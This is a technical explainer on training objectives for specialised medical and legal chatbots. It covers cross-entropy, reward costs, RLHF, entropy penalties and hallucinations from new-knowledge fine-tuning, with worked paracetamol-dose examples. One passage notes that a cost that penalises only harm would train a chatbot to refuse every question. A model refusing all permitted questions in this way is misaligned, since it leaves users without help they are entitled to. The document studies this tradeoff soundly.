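# Training objectives that penalise harmful or inaccurate answers in specialised chatbots

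## How a specialised chatbot is fine-tuned and what cross-entropy measures

A specialised chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to answer questions in one field, for example a patient's questions about a medicine or a tenant's about an eviction notice. Most of this training works by imitation. Developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model until it gives the words of those answers a high probability. Cross-entropy, the quantity they minimise, measures that probability. It doesn't account for whether a different answer would also be correct or how a mistake would affect the person who acts on it. Researchers, mostly in medicine, have tried to account for these things by reweighting the loss, adding examples of bad answers, or training on an explicit reward.

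### From a general model to a medical or legal one

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A program then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The model is called a policy when it is viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability.

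The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of general text and adjust its weights (the internal numbers that determine the scores) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text well but does not necessarily answer questions well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, gave medical prompts to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, before fine-tuning it. In one output they print, the model wrote the patient's next lines as well as the doctor's.

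Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a reference answer. Sun and colleagues used 5,000 patient-doctor exchanges. They trained with low-rank adaptation, a common method that saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. This changes which weights are updated but not the training objective. A legal chatbot is fine-tuned the same way on different text. The prompt might be a question about a notice period and the reference answer a lawyer's reply.

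A reference answer may be written by a language model rather than an expert. ChatGPT generated all 5,000 exchanges in Sun and colleagues' dataset from a database of diseases, according to their own description, although their abstract calls the material authentic conversations. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for four clinical tasks. Their reference answers came from physicians' diagnoses, one physician's sorting of patient messages, the answer key of a medical exam, and summaries written by GPT-4. Training treats all of these alike. Savage and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning in many ways simply trains the model to mimic the reference responses.

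### The loss, token by token

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reference answer. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model gives the reference token a probability $p$, and the position contributes $-\log p$ (the natural logarithm). A probability of 1 contributes 0, 0.60 contributes 0.51, 0.10 contributes 2.30 and 0.01 contributes 4.61. The loss is the average of these contributions over the answer.

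The formula gives every token equal weight. In an answer of 60 tokens, raising the probability of either the drug dose or a polite "please" from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers the loss by about 0.007. The formula also conditions each prediction on the earlier tokens of the reference answer, so during training the model never writes an answer of its own for anyone to check.

Sun and colleagues state that minimising this loss makes contextually accurate and medically relevant tokens more likely. This is true only to the extent that the reference tokens are themselves accurate and relevant, and it doesn't establish what happens to everything else the model might write. In their experiment, the fine-tuned model beat the original on every measure of word overlap with the reference answers, while GPT-4, acting as judge, marginally favoured the original. GPT-4's preference concerned conversational flow and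 no doctor graded the answers, so the results provide little evidence of whether fine-tuning improved or reduced medical accuracy. They are consistent with the loss having made the model's answers more similar to the reference answers, as intended.

How the loss treats the other tokens follows from its gradient. Take one position, and let $z_k$ be the model's score for token $k$. The probabilities are

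$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so that, if $r$ is the reference token, the loss at this position is $\ell = -z_r + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the second part with respect to $z_k$ gives $p_k$. The first part adds $-1$ when $k$ is the reference token and nothing otherwise. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the reference token} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

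Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. The score of the reference token rises, and rises faster the less probable the token was. The score of every other token falls in proportion to the probability it currently has. Nothing else enters the formula: a synonym, a typing error and a lethal instruction with the same probability get the same push. (In a real model the scores all depend on shared weights, so the pushes interfere with one another, but this is the signal that training sends back through those weights.)

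### Two models with the same loss

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a feverish child. The reference answer is "15" milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and for simplicity each number is a single token. Two models both give "15" a probability of 0.60 but differ in where they put most of the remaining probability.

| Next token | Stated cost | Model A | Model B |
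|---|---|---|---|
| "15" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "10" | 0 | 0.30 | about 0 |
| "150" | 100 | about 0 | 0.30 |
| Other, harmless wording | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Cross-entropy at this token** | | **0.51** | **0.51** |
| **Expected cost** | | **0** | **30** |

Clinical sources support the zero for "10". In *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, Alqahtani, Shati and colleagues (2026) followed a standard paediatric handbook in treating 10 to 15 mg/kg per dose as correct. The medical reference work StatPearls (2026) sets the maximum single dose for a child at 15 mg/kg.

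So "150" is ten times the maximum, though one such dose would not necessarily poison a particular child. The Merck Manual entry *Acetaminophen Poisoning* (O'Malley and O'Malley) puts the toxic amount at 150 mg/kg within 24 hours. Kanabar (2017), in *A clinical and safety review of paracetamol and ibuprofen in children*, cites reports of possible liver damage from single doses of 120 to 150 mg/kg, and explains that the threshold has been hard to establish, partly because people misremember what they gave. StatPearls regards toxicity as rare in children below 200 mg/kg, and Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Paracetamol poisoning* also uses 200 mg/kg. One dose is therefore fairly described as "potentially toxic". A second the same day would bring the total to 300 mg/kg, which is above all these thresholds.

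The cost of 100 is an assumption. If it were 1,000, Model B's expected cost would be 300, but the cross-entropy would still be 0.51. Medicine does support assigning a higher cost to doses that are too high than to doses that are too low. Alqahtani and colleagues report that low doses lead mainly to lasting fever, worry and return visits, while high doses carry a direct risk of liver damage. A token "5" might therefore be assigned a cost of 1.

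A chatbot's developers also cannot count on the parent to catch the error. Alqahtani and colleagues surveyed 330 caregivers at one Saudi emergency department and found that 81 had given a correct dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen, and 93% did not know the medicine's concentration. Professionals make dosing errors too. O'Malley and O'Malley describe several hundred reported overdoses of the intravenous form, several dozen of them fatal. Most of the overdoses happened because staff dosed the drug in milligrams when it is dispensed in millilitres.

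The gradient lowers the score of "10" in Model A and the score of "150" in Model B with the same strength, 0.30, even though "10" is an acceptable answer.

The effect is stranger when both alternatives occur in one model. Suppose a third model, C, gives "15" a probability of 0.60, "10" a probability of 0.30 and "150" a probability of 0.10. One gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, changes these to 0.74, 0.18 and 0.07. The toxic dose, "150", becomes less likely, but its probability falls by only a quarter, while that of the acceptable "10" falls by well over a third. This happens because the step lowers the score of the most probable alternative the most, whether or not it is harmful. As a result, the share of "150" among the non-reference answers rises from 25% to 29%.

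Cross-entropy is a reasonable objective if the model can fit the data perfectly. If training raised the probability of "15" to 1, both alternatives would have a probability of 0 and the expected cost would be zero. With many reference answers to the same question, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data, so if some experts write "15", some write "10" and none writes "150", a perfect fit gives "150" no probability. In practice, developers have a limited number of examples and users ask questions that are not among them, so some probability is always left over, and the loss does not specify where it should go. The loss can even rank a safer model below a more dangerous one. A model with 0.55 on "15" and 0.45 on "10" would never give a dangerous dose, yet its loss is 0.60, and a developer who picks the model with the lowest loss would choose Model B.

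One remedy is to give medically serious examples more weight in the loss. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) found only modest gains from standard fine-tuning in several Arabic-capable models and attributed them to uniform token-level training, which does not sufficiently account for differences in clinical risk. Modest gains could have other causes, but the arithmetic above makes this explanation plausible. It also shows that weighting has a limit, because multiplying the loss on the paracetamol question by some weight multiplies every push by the same factor. The pushes on "10" and "150" keep the same ratio, and Models A and B still have equal losses.

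### An objective that counts harm

What a developer would presumably want to minimise is the average cost of the answers that the model itself gives:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; c(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is a question of the kind users ask, $\pi$ is the policy, $y$ is a complete answer sampled from the policy, and $c(x,y)$ is the harm if someone relies on that answer. This expectation is over answers that the model writes, whereas the one in cross-entropy is over answers that experts wrote.

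The difference shows up in the gradient. In the single-token example the expected cost is $J = \sum_k p_k c_k$, and its derivative with respect to the score of token $k$ works out as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(c_k - J)$$

Training now lowers a token's score if its cost is above the model's current average and raises the score if its cost is below. For Model A, every term in the gradient is zero because the model has no costly answers to correct. For Model C, the average cost is 10. The gradient is 9 for "150", −6 for "15" and −3 for "10", so training lowers the score of the toxic dose and raises the scores of both acceptable ones, whereas cross-entropy lowered the score of "10" in the same model.

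To compute any of this, though, a developer needs $c_k$ for "150", which the reference answer does not provide. A set of reference answers shows that certain answers are good but gives no information about the others, so it does not distinguish "10" from "150". People cannot judge all the other answers by hand, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{450}$ different answers of 100 tokens. The developer needs a method that can assess answers nobody anticipated, or at least judgements on a sample of the answers that the model is likely to give.

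Sampling is what makes the objective workable for long answers. The program draws some answers from the model, obtains a cost for each, then raises the probability of those that did better than a baseline and lowers the probability of those that did worse. This is reinforcement learning, and its practitioners usually speak of a reward to be made large rather than a cost to be made small. (In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.)

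Training on sampled answers can penalise a harmful answer only when it appears in the sample. If the model writes "150" once in a thousand answers, a batch of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing it, so the entire penalty has to come from the few batches that contain it.

Someone also has to choose the values of $c$. If $c$ penalises only harm, a chatbot that declines every question has an expected penalty of zero, so training would favour refusing everything. To be usable, $c$ must also penalise failing to help, and the size of that penalty relative to the penalty for a wrong dose determines how cautious the chatbot becomes. With cross-entropy, nobody has to specify these relative sizes, which may be part of its appeal.

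### Where the judgements can come from

The easiest addition to a reference answer is a bad answer to compare it with. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs directly, typically after SFT. Savage and colleagues name the rejected answers as the key difference between the two methods. For their exam questions, they drew the rejected answer at random from the incorrect multiple-choice options. Each pair records that one answer is worse than another, but not how much worse. For example, the pair "15" over "1.5" (a useless dose) has the same form as the pair "15" over "150".

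A reward model extends the comparisons to new answers. It is a second model, trained on people's choices to give each answer a number $r$, usually on the assumption that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The gap between two rewards therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other. If every rater prefers "15" to both "1.5" and "150", those comparisons give no reason to score "150" lower than "1.5", even though the difference between them is grave. To capture that difference, raters would have to compare the two bad answers with each other or grade how serious each error is. A rater who does not know the right dose may well choose the answer that reads better.

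Where a question has a checkable answer, a verifier can replace the rater. For a paracetamol dose in mg/kg, the verifier could be a short program that finds the number in the answer and accepts anything from 10 to 15. Such a check is cheap to run and consistent, but it covers only what its author thought of. An answer that recommended 15 mg/kg every hour would pass, even though the sixth dose would exceed the daily maximum of 75 mg/kg that StatPearls gives for children aged 2 to 12. Nobody has a program that can check advice on whether to sign a settlement in this way.

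A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points, that a doctor or another language model uses to score an answer. It might award points for a correct dose and the correct interval between doses, and deduct many more for any dose above the maximum. Of these sources, a rubric comes closest to an explicit penalty for each error, because its author openly decides how much each one should count.

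### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The classic way to put such judgements to work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from the model that SFT produced. Developers sample answers from it and ask people to compare them, and they fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right)$$

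where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, held fixed. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows as the policy makes an answer much more probable than it was at the start, and the number $\beta$ sets its strength.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a fitted guess. It is most reliable on answers like those people compared, and without the penalty the policy tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. Keeping the policy near its starting point limits this, but it also limits how far training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer, as the paracetamol example shows. For a given $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose training starts from Model B and the reward is accurate, which is a generous assumption, with −100 for "150" and 0 for everything else. With $\beta = 10$,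 the probability of the toxic dose drops from 0.30 to about 2 in 100,000. With $\beta = 50$, it stops at 5.5%, however long the training runs, because the starting model gave that dose so much probability.

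## Training only on correct answers can leave wrong answers likely

The paracetamol example showed that two models can have the same loss while one is far more dangerous, but that example had only one reference answer. Theorists have proved that if experts supply thousands of answers, all of them correct, the model with the lowest cross-entropy will also make the fewest errors under a strong assumption about the experts. They have also proved that the model can fail badly without that assumption.

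### One answer shown, any correct answer accepted

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study the following situation. Each training question comes with one correct answer, which an expert picked from what may be an enormous set. A maths problem can have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach, wording or punctuation, and the same goes for a reply to a patient. Once the model is in use, any correct answer will do. If $C_x$ is the set of correct answers to question $x$, the error of a policy $\pi$ is the probability that it gives an answer outside that set:

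$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y \notin C_x} \pi(y \mid x)$$

This is the expected cost from the previous section with the cost of every wrong answer set to 1, so it doesn't reflect how serious each error is.

Minimising cross-entropy on the training set means choosing the policy that makes the observed answers most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show that this works if the expert's own policy belongs to a finite list $\Pi$ of candidates. For an expert who is always correct, and with $m$ training examples, the error of the chosen policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

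$$\frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about 1%.

This assumption is strong because the list has to include a description of how this particular expert answers, down to which of several suitable drugs she names first and how she words a warning. Joshi and colleagues consider it more reasonable to assume only that the rule for marking answers right or wrong comes from a finite list, and nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers. Under this weaker assumption, maximum likelihood can fail even if the list contains just two rules.

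Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, under the other both are, and the first rule is the true one. The expert always writes 0, which fits both rules however many examples she provides. A policy that writes 0 on every training question and 1 on every other question therefore has the highest possible likelihood, and if most questions are new, it is nearly always wrong. However, many policies tie for the highest likelihood, including the one that always writes 0, and the theorem shows only that some of these policies are bad. A real network trained only on zeros would presumably keep writing 0.

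Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail without a tie. Each candidate policy corresponds to one rule and spreads its probability evenly over the answers that rule accepts. Suppose there are 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them, and a rival rule accepts 10, of which only one is correct. If the expert happens to give that one answer every time, the rival policy assigns it a probability of 1/10, while the true policy assigns it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, which is right 10% of the time, and more data strengthens that choice.

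Joshi and colleagues give a method that succeeds under the weaker assumption, so the training data do contain enough information to do better. The method gives every candidate rule a starting weight of 1 and goes through the questions one at a time. For each question, it gives the answer with the most total weight behind it, then checks the expert's answer and drops every rule that would mark that answer wrong. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that would mark the method's own answer wrong, without feedback on whether that answer was in fact wrong.

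The total weight never grows under this procedure, because the method's answer had at least as much weight as the expert's. The true rule is never eliminated, and its weight doubles at every real mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is therefore $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total. With 1,000 candidate rules, the method makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it answers.

For a language model, the candidate rules might be every possible setting of a grading network's weights, which is too many for any computer to go through. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) call the method generally intractable for this reason in *Entropy Regularization*, and look for a correction that developers could add to ordinary fine-tuning.

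### A lower loss for a policy that errs a quarter of the time

Dhanakshirur and colleagues begin with a counterexample in which the expert's own policy is among the candidates and still loses outright. Every question has three possible answers, of which 1 and 2 are correct and 3 is wrong. The expert gives each correct answer half the time. Each rival policy favours one correct answer but gives the wrong one a probability of a quarter.

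| Policy on one question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (wrong) | Loss if the expert wrote 1 | Loss if the expert wrote 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Rival leaning towards 1 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.47 | 2.08 |
| Rival leaning towards 2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 2.08 | 0.47 |

A rival can favour 1 on some questions and 2 on others, and the candidates include a rival for every possible pattern. Suppose the training set has three questions and the expert happened to write 1, 2 and 1. One rival favours those same answers on those questions. Its average loss is 0.47 and the expert's is 0.69, so minimising cross-entropy selects the rival, even though the expert is never wrong and the rival answers wrongly a quarter of the time, including on the training questions.

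The same argument works for any number of examples, provided that the questions rarely repeat, so the proof draws the $m$ training questions from a pool that grows with $m$ (about half a million questions for 1,000 examples). The probability that all the questions differ is then above 1/8, which is enough to rule out a general guarantee. In practice the failure would be close to certain, because a rival still wins if it matches only 87% of the examples.

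The phrase "however large the sample" therefore needs a qualification. If the pool of questions stays fixed while the sample grows, the expert eventually writes both answers to every question. The best rival's loss then approaches 1.27, and cross-entropy correctly selects the expert's policy. Two independent expert answers to each of many questions are already enough, because even the best rival then misses about a quarter of the answers, which puts its loss at 0.87. In this construction, a second expert answer to each question helps more than any number of new questions, but fine-tuning sets usually have only one answer per question.

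The set of candidates is artificial. A model in it can memorise an expert's choices only by giving the wrong answer a probability of exactly a quarter, whereas a real network could learn to favour the observed answer without doing so. The counterexample shows that low cross-entropy on flawless data cannot by itself guarantee few errors. Any such guarantee needs a further assumption about the candidates, such as the finite list in Joshi and colleagues' positive result (here the list is infinite). The counterexample does not estimate how often fine-tuned chatbots err.

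### Adding a penalty for spread-out probability

The expert's policy in the counterexample differs from its rivals in using two answers instead of three. Dhanakshirur and colleagues would therefore like to penalise the number of answers to which a policy gives any probability at all. That number is hard to compute and has no useful gradient, so they substitute entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

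$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy, $H$, is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. At each position of the reference answer, the new loss adds $\lambda H$ to the usual $-\log p$ of the reference token, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expert's policy has an entropy of 0.69, and each rival policy has an entropy of 0.90. When $\lambda$ is above about 1.08, the rivals' extra entropy penalty is larger than their advantage in cross-entropy, so the expert's policy has a lower total loss.

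Dhanakshirur and colleagues also prove that a related penalty leads to low error under certain conditions, including that every answer a policy can give has at least some minimum probability. In a language model that minimum is tiny, and they accept that the theorem would then need far more data than anyone could supply. In one test, a version of the penalty closer to the theorem's ideal also cut accuracy from 47% with no penalty to 19% at the highest strength, so the case for the method rests on the experiments rather than the theorem.

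The researchers fine-tuned two open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three datasets. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems with numerical answers, MBPP contains short programming tasks checked by running the code, and MATH contains competition problems. The training data had one worked solution or program per problem.

| Benchmark | Model | Training / test problems | Cross-entropy alone | Best result with the penalty |
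|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 1,000 / 500 | 49.1% | 58.2% ($\lambda = 8$) |
| MBPP | 1.5 billion | 300 / 200 | 52.7% | 57.1% ($\lambda = 1$) |
| MATH | 7 billion | 1,000 / 200 | 42.0% | 47.2% ($\lambda = 4$) |

On GSM8K, accuracy rose with every increase in the penalty. On MBPP, it peaked at $\lambda = 1$, then fell to 53.4% at 3 and 53.8% at 6. Dhanakshirur and colleagues repeated each run with three or five random seeds, and the differences exceeded the variation between seeds. But every run used the same test problems, and a gain of 4 or 5 points on 200 problems is about ten problems. They also chose the best $\lambda$ using the same problems on which they report results, so the peak accuracies are probably slightly too high.

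A control experiment supports their explanation. They removed the worked solutions from GSM8K and trained the model to write only the final number, so that each problem had one acceptable answer. If the penalty works by taking probability away from wrong answers when there are several right ones, it should do little here. Accuracy started at 11.2%. They claimed no gain at any penalty strength, and at $\lambda = 8$ accuracy fell to 5.6%.

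These figures come from greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. With sampling, the gains were about twice as large, for example from 38.3% to 57.3% on GSM8K. Dhanakshirur and colleagues point out that a sharper distribution behaves like one sampled at a lower temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer), so part of this gain needs no new training objective. Turning sampling off raises the ordinary model's GSM8K score from 38.3% to 49.1%.

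More importantly, Dhanakshirur and colleagues don't report how the two models scored before fine-tuning. Both were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions, and training such a model on a thousand textbook solutions can make it worse. Without the original scores, nobody can tell whether the penalty improved the models or only limited the damage from fine-tuning.

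### A sharper distribution need not be a safer one

Would the penalty help a medical or legal chatbot? Its gradient gives some reason for doubt. With $z_k$ again standing for the score of token $k$,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

Reducing entropy therefore raises the score of every token whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest, regardless of which tokens are correct. Suppose a tenant asks how many days he has to answer an eviction notice, and the model gives the wrong period a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45. The threshold $e^{-H}$ is 0.50, so the entropy penalty raises the score of the wrong period. On a training question, the cross-entropy term counteracts this because it contains the reference answer. On a new question there is no such correction, and a model that has learned to concentrate probability on one answer may do so even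 when that answer is wrong.

Before any sharpening, 45% of tenants would get the right period from sampled answers, and someone who asked twice would get two different answers about half the time, which might prompt him to check. A fully sharpened model would tell every tenant the same wrong thing. (How training affects a model's expressed confidence comes up again with rewards that allow "I don't know".)

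Sharpening probably helps in mathematics because wrong answers to a problem tend to differ from one another, so the right answer is often the most probable one even when its probability is modest. Mistakes in medicine and law are often less random. An outdated guideline or a neighbouring jurisdiction's rule may appear in the pretraining text more often than the correct one, which makes the wrong answer the most probable.

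Developers also need a way to choose $\lambda$. The value that gave the best result on GSM8K with worked solutions halved accuracy when the targets were bare answers, and on MBPP nearly all of the gain had disappeared by $\lambda = 3$. Dhanakshirur and colleagues could detect these losses because a program checked every answer. Without a verifier, a developer would see only that the model had become more consistent.

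### Correct answers that the model did not know

The theory so far treats a policy as a list of probabilities. A real language model has already learned many facts before fine-tuning starts, and training it on a correct reference answer can make it worse at recalling them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) made this effect well known with an experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time.

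Gekhman and colleagues first tested which facts the model already knew. They asked it short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?", each with ten different sets of example questions. For every set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones, which gave 170 answers per question. A fact counted as unknown if none of these was correct, as happened for 36% of the questions. The others were highly known (the most probable answer was always right), maybe known (it was sometimes right) or weakly known (only a sampled answer was ever right). The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples. Every reference answer was correct, and the sets varied only in their share of unknown facts. The test questions concerned other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

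The table gives accuracy when the model did best on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. It also gives accuracy after 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised everything.

| Fine-tuning data | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
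| Maybe known only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model gave wrong answers about almost half of the facts it had known best. Gekhman and colleagues call such errors hallucinations with respect to pre-existing knowledge. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared as it learned the unknown ones. In a regression over all the runs, predicted accuracy was 36.9%, plus 7.3 points times the share of the data made up of known facts the model had learned, minus 8.3 points times the share made up of unknown facts it had learned. Accuracy also fell, though less, on kinds of questions that did not occur in training.

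Stopping training early and removing the unknown facts each avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the reference answer to each unknown question with "I don't know", in a training set where half the questions were unknown. After 50 passes, the model trained on the original answers got 38.8% of all questions right and 61.2% wrong. The model trained with the replacements answered only 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so overall it got 34% right and 21% wrong, and left 44% unanswered. It lost a few correct answers but avoided about two-thirds of the wrong ones, which would be worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

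Later work suggests that the effect matters in practice, although this experiment used one model, now old, that gave answers of a few words, and trained it for fifty passes, far more than developers normally use. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They further pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it for three passes. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as university, concerned people not covered in the pretraining, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people who were covered fell by more than half. They checked their key results on other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

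Gekhman and colleagues had varied the overall share of unknown facts, but Dang and colleagues found that it matters more whether a type of fact is entirely new. A small number of unknown universities did severe damage when the training data contained no familiar universities, and much less when it contained some. How far the errors spread also depended more on similar wording than on similar meaning. After training on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by about 17 to 19% on tasks with similar wording, whether or not they meant the same thing, and by about 6% on tasks with different wording. This would be a concern for a medical chatbot, since questions about doses of a new drug are worded much like questions about doses of an old one.

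Two papers from 2026 confirm the basic effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, accuracy on known facts that were left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only known facts. *Stick to What You Know* reproduces the effect with open-ended instructions, which are closer to what a chatbot's users write than the short questions Gekhman and colleagues used.

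Researchers still disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model learns to give answers that are not based on what it knows, but they did not distinguish this from forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* favours forgetting. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the name in the question after training on new facts. As a remedy, they trained a model on unknown facts and then used known facts for the last fifth of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, even though the test facts were not in the fine-tuning data. This is evidence against forgetting in the sense of erasure, because examples about other people could hardly have restored erased facts.

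The cause matters to developers of specialised chatbots because filtering out unfamiliar facts may remove the material the chatbot is supposed to learn. Putting familiar examples last would let them keep that material, and it worked better than mixing the same examples evenly into the data. Dang and colleagues tested this only on short factual questions and simple reasoning about them.

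## Medical fine-tuning that keeps cross-entropy and changes the weights or the data

Dang and colleagues avoided most of the damage from unfamiliar facts by reordering the training examples, without changing the loss. Repairs of this kind are practical because cross-entropy needs only reference answers, which a hospital or law firm may already have on file. Developers don't have to write bad answers, train a reward model or sample from the chatbot during training. Training is also stable, because every step trains the chatbot towards a fixed text and there is no reward model whose mistakes it could learn to exploit. Developers can make serious cases count for more by multiplying their loss by a number, and they can remove bad examples.

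### Giving serious cases more weight

*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* takes the first route. The researchers used 32,000 questions from Arabic-speaking patients, each with a health professional's answer. A classifier read each question and estimated the probabilities $p_{nc}$, $p_n$ and $p_c$ that the case was non-critical, neutral or critical. Training then multiplies the loss on every token of the answer by

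$$w = a\,p_{nc} + b\,p_n + c\,p_c$$

The researchers tried a mild setting ($a = 0.75$, $c = 1.25$), a balanced one (0.5 and 1.5) and a strong one (0.25 and 1.75), all with $b = 1$. They fine-tuned ten small models, the largest with about 700 million parameters. *A Severity-Based Curriculum Learning Strategy for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, by the same team (Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi, 2026), gives two cross-entropy figures missing from the first paper, for Al-Atlas and LFM2-350M.

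| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Mild | Balanced | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2-Base | 54.04% | 59.71% | 59.75% | 66.14% | 65.91% |
| AraGPT2-Medium | 59.16% | 60.14% | 60.48% | 67.18% | 60.55% |
| Bloomz-560M | 63.59% | 63.65% | 63.91% | 65.52% | 63.79% |
| Al-Atlas-0.5B | 61.03% | 61.52% | 62.03% | 66.83% | 65.02% |
| GPT2-Small-Arabic | 56.40% | 58.88% | 62.01% | 63.06% | 60.92% |
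| LFM2-350M | 63.34% | 63.72% | 65.24% | 66.60% | 64.08% |
| LFM2-700M | 63.46% | 63.88% | 64.63% | 67.18% | 64.25% |
| Dialect-ar-gpt-2021 | 60.41% | 60.73% | 62.12% | 67.13% | 60.52% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.83% | 57.96% | 58.68% | 66.86% | 65.15% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.43% | 61.40% | 62.87% | 65.06% | 62.53% |

The balanced setting scores highest for every model, on average 5 points above cross-entropy, but the weights behind these gains are close to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier called a question about a neck lump critical, with probabilities of 32%, 32% and 36%, and the question's balanced weight is 1.02. A question about a tooth infection (37%, 35% and 28%) gets about 0.96, so the neck lump question counts about 7% more.

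Other questions may have had more extreme weights, since a classifier that was certain a case was critical would produce a weight of 1.5, but that doesn't explain the pattern across the settings. The balanced weight for every possible question is exactly halfway between the mild and strong weights, yet AraGPT2-Medium scored 67.18% with balanced weights, compared with 60.48% with mild weights, 60.55% with strong weights and 60.14% with no weighting. It is hard to see how weighting by severity could produce such a spike. A difference in learning rate or in the number of passes through the data could more easily explain it, but the paper gives neither figure and reports no repeated runs.

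The team's other paper adds to the doubt. In it, Alansary and colleagues left all the weights at 1 and trained in three stages, first on mild cases, then on mild and moderate ones, and finally on all cases. Training thus included mild cases in every stage and critical cases only in the last, which is nearly the reverse of giving critical cases more weight. The average score still rose from 61.2% to 65.0%, compared with 66.2% for balanced weighting. If favouring mild cases helps about as much as favouring critical ones, the emphasis on severity probably doesn't explain the improvement.

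The classifier chose among three categories and was right only about 52% of the time. Its only input was the question, so a dangerous sentence in a reference answer gets extra weight whenever the patient's complaint sounds serious.

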